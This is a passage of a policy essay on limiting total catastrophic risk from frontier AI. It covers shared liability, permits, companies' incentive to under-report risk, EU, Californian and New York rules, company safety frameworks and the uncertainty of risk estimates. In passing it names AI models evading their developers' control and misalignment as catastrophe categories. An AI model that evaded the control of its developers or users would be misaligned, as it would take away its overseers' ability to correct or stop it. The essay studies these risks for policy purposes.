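Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it, the other frontier companies would have to cover the remainder in proportion to their riskiness. Suppose the damage is $300 billion and the responsible company can pay $100 billion. If there are four other frontier companies, with riskiness in the ratio 4:3:2:1, they owe $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. Friedman takes the idea from American state funds that pay the claims of failed insurers. A formula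 would estimate each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits calculates what each bank owes.

Victims would get more money, and each company would have a reason to watch its rivals. A company that invents a better method of controlling AI may now prefer to keep it secret. Under shared liability, it would want competitors to use the method, since it might have to pay for their failures. Friedman also expects companies to spot dangers sooner than a regulator could. The proposal would need a legal system that holds individual companies liable, because shared liability begins only after a court has found one of them responsible.

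Companies might take less care if others shared the bill, so Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay. But bankrupting a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough could do more harm than good. Friedman therefore also considers having the others start paying at a fixed sum, with their payments treated as loans.

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain. A victim could then claim the whole loss from any liable company that helped supply the product. By contrast, Friedman's proposal would reach competitors that had nothing to do with the product.

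The inputs Friedman suggests measure a company's size better than its danger. A company that removed all its safeguards would owe no more, because its computing power, model size and revenue would stay the same. A developer that gave away a dangerous open-weight model might have little revenue and owe less than a careful company with many customers. Dividing the bill by Shapley values would follow the danger more closely, but somebody would first have to estimate the risks. Companies would also have a reason to split, because a company could put its riskiest project in a separate firm with few assets and leave its rivals with most of the bill.

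Shared liability divides the cost of a catastrophe among developers without setting how much risk each may take, so it does not cap total risk. The whole industry would also struggle to pay $16 trillion, so even together the companies would be judgment-proof for the worst cases.

Insurance markets could add only a little. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Developers would pay the investors each year, and those with worse safety audits would pay more. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could at first cover $350 million to $500 million, which is at most about 0.003% of $16 trillion.

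In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a single insurer they own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Competing insurers sometimes charge too little for risk, and a single insurer would have less reason to do so. It would also see every member's risk, so it could estimate the total risk even if it could never pay for the worst outcome.

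Paying damages cannot bring back a million people. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim damages or pay them, so liability would give a company no extra reason to avoid it. For such harms, a society needs a limit that applies before they happen.

### The incentive to under-report

If permits cost $5 million per unit of risk, every company gains $5 million for each unit it leaves out of its report, however safe its models are. A risk tax or liability formula based on companies' own estimates would create the same incentive to underreport.

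Weitzman observed that companies have a reason to distort information before a regulator sets a price or a limit, but cannot hide what they do afterwards if the regulator can measure it. In the EU, independent verifiers certify each company's emissions, and a company pays €100 for every tonne it emits without a permit. In 2019, a permit cost about €20 to €29, much less than the fine. Even so, the European Court of Auditors found that some industries received more free permits than they needed to cover their emissions, because the first benchmarks were based on poor data.

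Nobody can check a reported 3 in a million chance of catastrophe against what happens that year. A regulator would have to find errors by examining models, records and safety tests, and it would miss some. If it caught one in ten of the developers that under-reported their risk, the fine would have to be more than ten times the gain from under-reporting to deter a company that cared only about money.

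The regulator could also start from cautious default estimates of risk, as with pesticides, so that a company that withheld evidence would use up more of its share. A company could still choose the evidence most favorable to it, so the regulator would need assessors whom the company neither chose nor paid.

### Agreements between companies

Without a regulator, the companies might try to agree on shares among themselves, but they could then be sued, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports a case that subscribers to four chatbots filed in California on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

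The complaint alleges that most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed agreement. Public statements of support are much less specific than a signed agreement on shares. A contract that gave A 7.2 units and B 3.6 would look more like a cartel, because it would fix how much each rival may do.

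The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A regulator that set the shares by law would therefore avoid much of the antitrust problem. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, but suggests writing an exemption into the law to remove doubt.

The companies disagree about how much permission they need. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without an exemption or new legislation. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. President Trump also rejected calls for regulation, but later said he would set up an AI task force.

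### Developers outside the scheme

A national law would still not reach developers in other countries. Suppose the members of a scheme use all 12 units of the total tolerance and a developer elsewhere adds 5. The members would have to cut their own risk by 42% to bring the total from 17 back to 12. If the outside developer added 12, they would have to cut their risk to zero.

Strict limits may also drive companies abroad. In climate policy this is called carbon leakage, and the EU gives industry free permits to prevent it. Free permits still made up more than 40% of the total in 2020, and the European Court of Auditors found that the EU had not targeted them well at the industries most likely to leave. Bornstein and Bedi expect the same problem with AI and would also give permits away. This would help if companies left because permits were expensive, but not if they left because the limit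 stopped them from building a model. The risk from companies that left would no longer be counted.

If countries agreed on a world total for AI risk, they would have to divide it among themselves before dividing it among developers. They face the same problem with the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit without exceeding a chosen level of warming. The EU produced about 8.5% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2018 and had just under 7% of its people, so sharing by past emissions would give it about a quarter more than sharing equally per person. For AI, the gap would be far wider, because few countries have a frontier developer. Equal shares per person would give most of the total to countries that would have no use for their shares unless they could sell them.

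In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Such an effort would still need someone to be responsible for the total risk tolerance. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an international body called MAGIC for a similar role. Only MAGIC could develop AI with more than a certain amount of computing power. National regulators that it certified would supervise projects below that level, and small projects would be exempt from its rules. Regulators would monitor the risk of catastrophe and could halt development or withdraw a model if the risk passed an acceptable threshold.

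A cap on computing power is easier to enforce than a cap on risk, because large projects need a lot of expensive hardware. But it limits the size of each project, not the number of projects or the danger of each one, so it is another per-model rule. To keep total risk within a limit, the body would also need the power to demand risk estimates from every developer, including governments, to send inspectors to check those estimates, and to refuse a new model once the limit was reached, even if the model passed every test. It would also need some leverage over countries that did not take part, such as control over the supply of advanced chips, though that would do nothing about open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

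## Do current laws and company frameworks limit the total?

Enforcing a limit on total risk would sometimes require refusing a model that had passed every test, because other models had already used up the limit. None of the main laws on frontier AI gives anyone the power to do this. They do require companies to assess their models, and some of those assessments go to public offices that could in principle add them up.

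### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU market. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The final code's safety chapter is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

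The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information and recall models.

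Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. The risks must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the signatory defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

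The company must also judge the model's overall systemic risk, so a model could be judged unacceptable even if each of its four risks looks tolerable on its own. If each risk were a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year, the company would have to justify a total of about 4 in 100,000. But the Code gives no method for combining the risks and no figure for acceptable risk.

It also makes it harder for a company to gain extra allowances by splitting a product. The glossary in *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, defines a model's risk as generally coming from all its versions combined. A company that sells one model as three products therefore has to assess them together.

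The Code thus accounts for extra risk domains and split products, but not for the number of models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each had five models, and each carried an overall risk of 4 in 100,000, the yearly total would be about 3 in 1,000 if the risks added. Every company could still have complied, because the Code applies to each model separately.

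A company considers other developers' models only to assess the risk of its own model. Signatories gather information on what rival models can do, and the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems. A signatory should therefore consider whether its model becomes more dangerous in combination with a rival's, but it doesn't have to add the rival's risk to its own.

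A competitor's model can also reduce a company's duties. Under the Code, a signatory does not have to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but each stronger open-weight release removes the duty for more models.

A company may skip some steps, such as outside testing, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model" that has already passed. The company may ignore minor increases in capability that don't materially increase risk. If the new model completes the full assessment, it can become the reference for the next one, so small differences could build up over a series of models.

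Every signatory sends its framework and its model reports to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Touzet and colleagues wanted developers' results to reach a single regulator, and this arrangement comes close. But the AI Office could not add up the results, because companies may express an estimate as a probability, a range of damage in euros or a word such as "moderate". If the AI Office required a yearly probability for each risk, it could at least work out an upper bound on the total.

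CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which signatories considered combining companies' forecasts of when AI will reach more dangerous levels of capability into one forecast for the whole industry. These are forecasts of dates, not estimates of risk, but companies could pool risk estimates in a similar way.

The number of models under the rules may grow quickly. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts who led the drafting cite estimates that there will be hundreds of such models within a few years. They want the Commission to confine the rules to the most advanced models. That would keep the workload manageable, but the excluded models would still add to the total risk, and their developers would no longer have to report on them.

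### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

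The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

The cut-off in California's definition is almost the same as the 50 deaths that anchor the British criterion line. But the British limit also includes a maximum frequency, 1 in 5,000 per year, and California's definition has none. The definition specifies which disasters count, but each company decides how likely they are allowed to be.

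The definition requires a single incident, so it leaves out harm that accumulates across several. Ten separate cyberattacks that each did $200 million in damage would not meet it, although one that did $1.1 billion would. The definition also concerns what one developer's model contributes. If 40 developers each had a small risk of causing such an incident, the definition would not add those risks together.

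SB 53 is stricter than several companies' frameworks in one respect. The law lets a company leave out the risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. A company therefore cannot dismiss the risk of its model giving instructions for a weapon just because a rival's chatbot also gives them.

Companies set their own thresholds under the law. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The law does not require the office to add these risks up. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but a count of incidents is of little use for estimating the chance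 of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, the law lets the company change its framework, even to a weaker one, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text has the same cut-offs as California's law and also refers to one developer's model and a single incident. A new state office has begun registering large developers, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reports in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report of aggregated incident information,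 according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

A further New York bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would come closer to setting a tolerance. It would require the office to adopt minimum standards for company frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The state government would then have to decide what level is unreasonable, but the standards would apply to each company's framework separately. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026, and LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows no later action.

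Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that there was still no federal law with general rules for private AI systems in early November 2026. It also reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly state how large the risk of catastrophic harm from AI was. A regulator would need such estimates from the companies to enforce a total.

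### Tolerances in company frameworks

These laws let companies set the thresholds, so each company's own framework largely determines how much risk the company may take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, graded 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two colleagues of the researchers who did the grading reviewed the scores for consistency.

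Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

SaferAI graded only what the frameworks contained, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the evaluation, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own advice. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

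Setting a risk tolerance was one of the weakest areas. All the companies scored below 10% except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). The companies did better at describing unacceptable outcomes in words, and eight of the 12 scored at least 25% on this. OpenAI and xAI also gave figures for the harm, but neither gave a probability for it. xAI set no tolerance for loss of control.

The companies also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI's cut-off is one hundred deaths or $1 billion. Even if both companies stated a probability, a regulator could not simply add the two probabilities, because they would refer to disasters of different sizes.

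The total also depends on changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on monitoring such changes.

The table shows what four of the frameworks judge and how they treat other developers' models.

| Framework | What the company judges | Size of harm stated | Effect of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Whether a model has passed a capability threshold | None | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
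| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether a model has "High" or "Critical" capability in a risk category | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether a model has reached a critical capability level | None | Google DeepMind may adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
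| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | None | A model is critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without it |

Anthropic's previous framework committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new framework, which SaferAI's scores do not cover, and removed its unilateral commitments to pause. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do resembles a fixed share of a risk budget, because it limits the company even when stopping is expensive. Without that promise, Anthropic has more freedom to keep up with competitors when its safeguards fall behind.

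### Relaxing safeguards when a rival has weaker ones

Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks took competitors' models into account when judging their own risk. Under its May 2025 clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer's model passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems and press the US government to reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival had developed or released such a model, provided the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

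These clauses have become broader. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause.

The companies have a serious argument for them. Anthropic reasoned that once a rival's poorly guarded model exists, its own model would add only a small amount of risk. OpenAI argues that the release of such a model limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. The argument is most convincing for biological misuse, where attackers may all move to the least guarded model. Companies may also worry about losing ground to competitors, although Williams and colleagues found no framework that gives this as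 a reason.

To use such a clause properly, a company has to judge a rival's model, and companies find even their own models hard to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that relies on a rival's publicity may overestimate what the rival's model can do, or miss safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. Either mistake makes relaxing the company's own safeguards seem safer than it is.

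Meta's test fails in a different way when two companies release equally dangerous models. Read literally, it counts neither model as critical, because a catastrophe could occur with the other model alone, even though together they create the risk. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### How small increases add up

The total can rise even if the comparisons are accurate. Suppose every framework lets a company relax its safeguards if doing so raises the total risk by no more than 10% above its current level. If each company uses the full 10%, the first raises the total from 100 units to 110, and the second raises it to 121. After eight such decisions the total has more than doubled, and after 25 it is nearly 11 times what it was, even though every company has followed its framework.

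Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that does not notice the water heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

Companies could instead measure increases in risk from a fixed baseline. Williams and colleagues, citing Alaga and Chen, give the example of the models available in 2023. If the total may not rise more than 10% above its 2023 level, the first company's increase uses up the whole allowance, and the second has to keep its safeguards. But if each company counts only its own increase above the 2023 level, 25 companies could still add 10 units each and take the total from 100 to 350. A fixed baseline therefore limits the total only if someone tracks what all the companies have added.

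OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival stops companies from undercutting one another, but they could still all end up almost as risky as the least careful one. Suppose five companies each create 1 unit of accident risk. If one lets its risk rise to 10, the total is 14, and if the other four then rise to 9 each, the total is 46. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this if OpenAI can measure overall risk. Anthropic's 2025 clause had no such condition.

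These frameworks come closest to discussing a total in the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards. OpenAI's clause limits how much the overall risk may change, and Anthropic's left it to the government to bring the overall risk down to an acceptable level, but neither specified what level of overall risk would be too high.

### Does anyone hold a total?

None of these laws and frameworks sets an aggregate tolerance, and nobody is responsible for maintaining one. The Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety from November 2026, did not set one either, because it included no common risk limits.

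The European AI Office is the closest to being able to limit total risk, because it receives reports on models from many of the leading developers. It would still need a numerical limit, risk estimates that it could add up, and the authority to refuse a model that would push the total over the limit. A revision of the Code might provide the estimates, and the experts who led the drafting want the Commission to review the Code about every two years. The numerical limit and the authority to refuse models would probably require new legislation.

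## Are risk estimates good enough to be budgeted?

An office responsible for keeping total risk under a limit could refuse a model only if it could show that the model would take the total over that limit. It would need a risk estimate for every model, and nobody can yet measure these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main argument against using risk thresholds for AI. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

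### Which number counts as the estimate?

Suppose an analyst's best guess is that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Analysts often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. Here the median is 1 in 100,000 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so there is a 68% chance that the true risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

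The mean is much higher than the median, because being ten times too low is a far bigger error in absolute terms than being ten times too high. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A factor of ten gives σ = 2.3, so the mean is about 14 times the median. The table compares three statistics with a share of 1 in 50,000 per year.

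| Statistic | Estimated risk per year | Compared with the share |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Half |
| Mean | 1 in 7,100 | 7 times |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 2,300 | 22 times |

Whether the model passes depends on which statistic the rules specify. A budget should use the mean. If a risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, which is the mean. Means also add up correctly across models, even when the same mistake affects every estimate, whereas medians generally do not.

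The mean depends mostly on the cases the analyst knows least about. In this example, 90% of it comes from the 16% chance that the true risk is more than ten times the median. A second analyst who agreed on the median but thought that one standard deviation was only a factor of three would get a mean of about 1 in 55,000, and the model would pass.

### What a clean record can prove

Experience would normally settle such a disagreement. Suppose AI companies run 50 models for ten years each, or 500 model-years, without a catastrophe. If each model has a yearly risk p of causing one, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 0.6% per model-year.

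That bound is 600 times a limit of 1 in 100,000. Lowering it to the limit would take about 300,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 7,500 years for 40 models. The calculation also treats all model-years alike, although a safe year with an old model is weak evidence about the risk from a much more capable new one.

Smaller incidents could provide evidence sooner, and Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such events are poorly documented. Even for cyberattacks, databases of known vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part.

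### Estimates built from scenarios

Without a long record, analysts have to estimate a risk from its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the nine cyberattack models described earlier. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators, such as test scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each step. The experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from those ranges into a distribution of total harm.

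Murray and colleagues point out that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong than a verbal one. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage but losses stay flat, the analysts know they have to revise it. This works for common crimes, but a catastrophe forecast would be tested by the same events it is supposed to help prevent.

Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, give two reasons why risk estimates may be too low. Analysts can model only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so many current estimates are lower bounds. They also assume in most models that the inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at helping that code evade detection.

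The independence assumption can greatly lower a risk estimate. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI gives the attacker either a 10% or a 90% chance of success at each step, with both equally likely. If the analyst treats the five uncertainties as independent, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If one underlying ability determines all five, the chance is either 10% at every step or 90% at every step, and the average chance of completing the attack is about 30%, nearly ten times as high.

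More detailed models do not necessarily give better estimates. A model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can create a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. They recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can assign probabilities to outcomes that nobody has imagined. A list of scenarios can include "anything else", but we have no evidence for calculating its probability. A society can hold part of its risk budget in reserve for such outcomes, and Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend an ample buffer. The size of the reserve would depend on how cautious the society chose to be, and nobody could prove that it was large enough.

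### Has society already spent its budget?

Asking experts directly avoids some of this modelling. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

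The survey covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Experts rated the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new efforts to reduce AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts by governments and other organisations.

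| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new efforts | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with pragmatic efforts, the average estimate for each of the 24 risks was more than 5%. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% per year. If a society tolerates a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, any one of these risks would exceed the whole budget a hundredfold.

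An office could not find the total by adding the 24 figures. Even at 5% each, they would add up to 120%, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the risks were independent, 5% each would give about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. If they all led to the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 12%, the highest of the 24 figures. The researchers did not ask about the combined probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Some categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

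The figures are probably too high for this kind of budget. The survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died, and its 24 risks include inequality and environmental damage. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The researchers describe the results as averages of belief, not measured frequencies.

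Surveys that use a narrower definition produce much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, counting only events that kill at least 10% of humanity. That is roughly 1 in 1,500 per year, still about seven times the invented tolerance. The institute also asked four leading AI models, whose median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030 but only 0.01%, the same as the tolerance, within the next 12 months.

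Experts also disagree when they use the same definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. An office that had to choose between these estimates, which differ by a factor of about 170, would in effect be deciding whether any of the risk budget was left to allocate.

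If the office believed the higher estimates, it would have no shares to give out. A strictly applied budget would then ban frontier AI, including models already in use. A society unwilling to do that could set a limit that falls each year. Suppose the risk starts at 1% per year and halves annually. It would drop below the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year in the eighth year. The first seven years would carry a combined risk of about 2%, as much as 200 years at the tolerance.

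A falling limit has an advantage when estimates are poor, because halving the estimated total still halves the true total if every estimate is too low by the same factor. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same safeguards as most effective at reducing it. The office could therefore tell whether risk was falling before it could tell whether the risk was acceptable, provided the errors did not change from year to year.

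### False precision and convenient numbers

A figure such as 1 in 7,100 looks more exact than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues instead use bands that each cover about a factor of ten, which an office can still add together. If ten models each have a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, their total risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The models therefore fit within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but they may exceed a limit of 1 in 50,000.

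Verbal risk ratings avoid the appearance of precision, but they cannot be added together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes risks as "low" or "very unlikely", for example. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on it, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". An outsider cannot tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

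Uncertainty also makes it easier to under-report risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use it to get the result they want, with an added "veneer of plausibility". Small adjustments are enough, since lowering each of five probabilities by 30% reduces their product to about a sixth of its original value.

Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the final number. For a biological attack, one might estimate the chance that the attacker acquires a pathogen and another the chance that the attacker releases it successfully. But each assessor has to estimate the chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Otherwise, the method again falsely assumes that the steps are independent.

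Outside review can also catch weak arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, non-public material to review that case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, and the finding doesn't imply that Anthropic slanted it, but a regulator who had entered "very low" in a risk budget would have relied on an argument that informed reviewers did not accept.

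Abolishing limits would not remove the temptation, because a company without a limit can see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Setting a limit in advance prevents this but puts more pressure on the estimate.

### Is a share a permission to create risk?

A company may treat its share of the risk budget as an entitlement. Suppose its share is 5 in a million per year and its risk is 4 in a million. A new safeguard would halve the risk for $2 million a year, but the company already complies, so the budget gives it no reason to pay for the safeguard.

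British safety law deals with this by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, as in the pandemic estimate used earlier, lowering its yearly probability by 2 in a million is worth $32 million a year, so the company would have to buy the $2 million safeguard.

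The two rules can work together. Koessler and colleagues write that many industries use an upper threshold, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower one, below which no further action is needed. The ALARP duty applies between the two. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower is 1 in a million. A share of an AI budget could serve as the upper threshold.

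Critics call ALARP vague and say it discourages innovation. ALARP also conflicts with tradable permits. If the company installed the safeguard and sold the 3 units it no longer needed, the buyer could add as much risk as the safeguard had removed. To preserve the reduction in risk, the regulator would have to cancel some permits as safeguards improved.

### How far do nuclear power and aviation help?

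Other industries have used numerical limits for decades, but they started with better information. An OECD account of a meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit discusses comparisons with nuclear power and aviation under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants noted that frontier AI changes constantly, has little incident data and can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

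That reply is partly right. The first large study to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster from component failures appeared in 1975, before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But engineers could break a reactor into pumps, valves and power supplies and estimate how often each would fail. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like that, and that it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Nuclear history therefore supports starting to estimate AI risk, but gives little reason to expect estimates of the same quality.

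Participants at the meeting also warned against applying one standard of evidence to every domain. For loss of control, an office might rely on required safeguards instead of a calculated probability, much as the FAA does for evacuation equipment.

### From a share to a test score

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should not yet base decisions on risk estimates alone. They propose using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, which companies can check more reliably. The company or regulator first states what level of risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how particular capabilities could lead to harm and look for the point at which the risk would exceed that level without further safeguards.

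Anthropic's first safety policy had a similar structure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as setting capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The policy did not derive those levels or safeguards from a share of any total risk tolerance.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions, not determine them. In their approach, a company could keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax if it had good reason to doubt the risk estimate, or if the capability was very beneficial. This is sensible for one company with unreliable estimates, but a budget that every company may override does not cap total risk. A regulator could instead use the estimates to set capability thresholds once a year and make them binding until the next review. Companies could then dispute the risk model at the review, but not in the week before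 a release.

Campos and colleagues use paired limits to link risk explicitly to capability. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench needs level 3 security against theft to keep the yearly risk below 1%.

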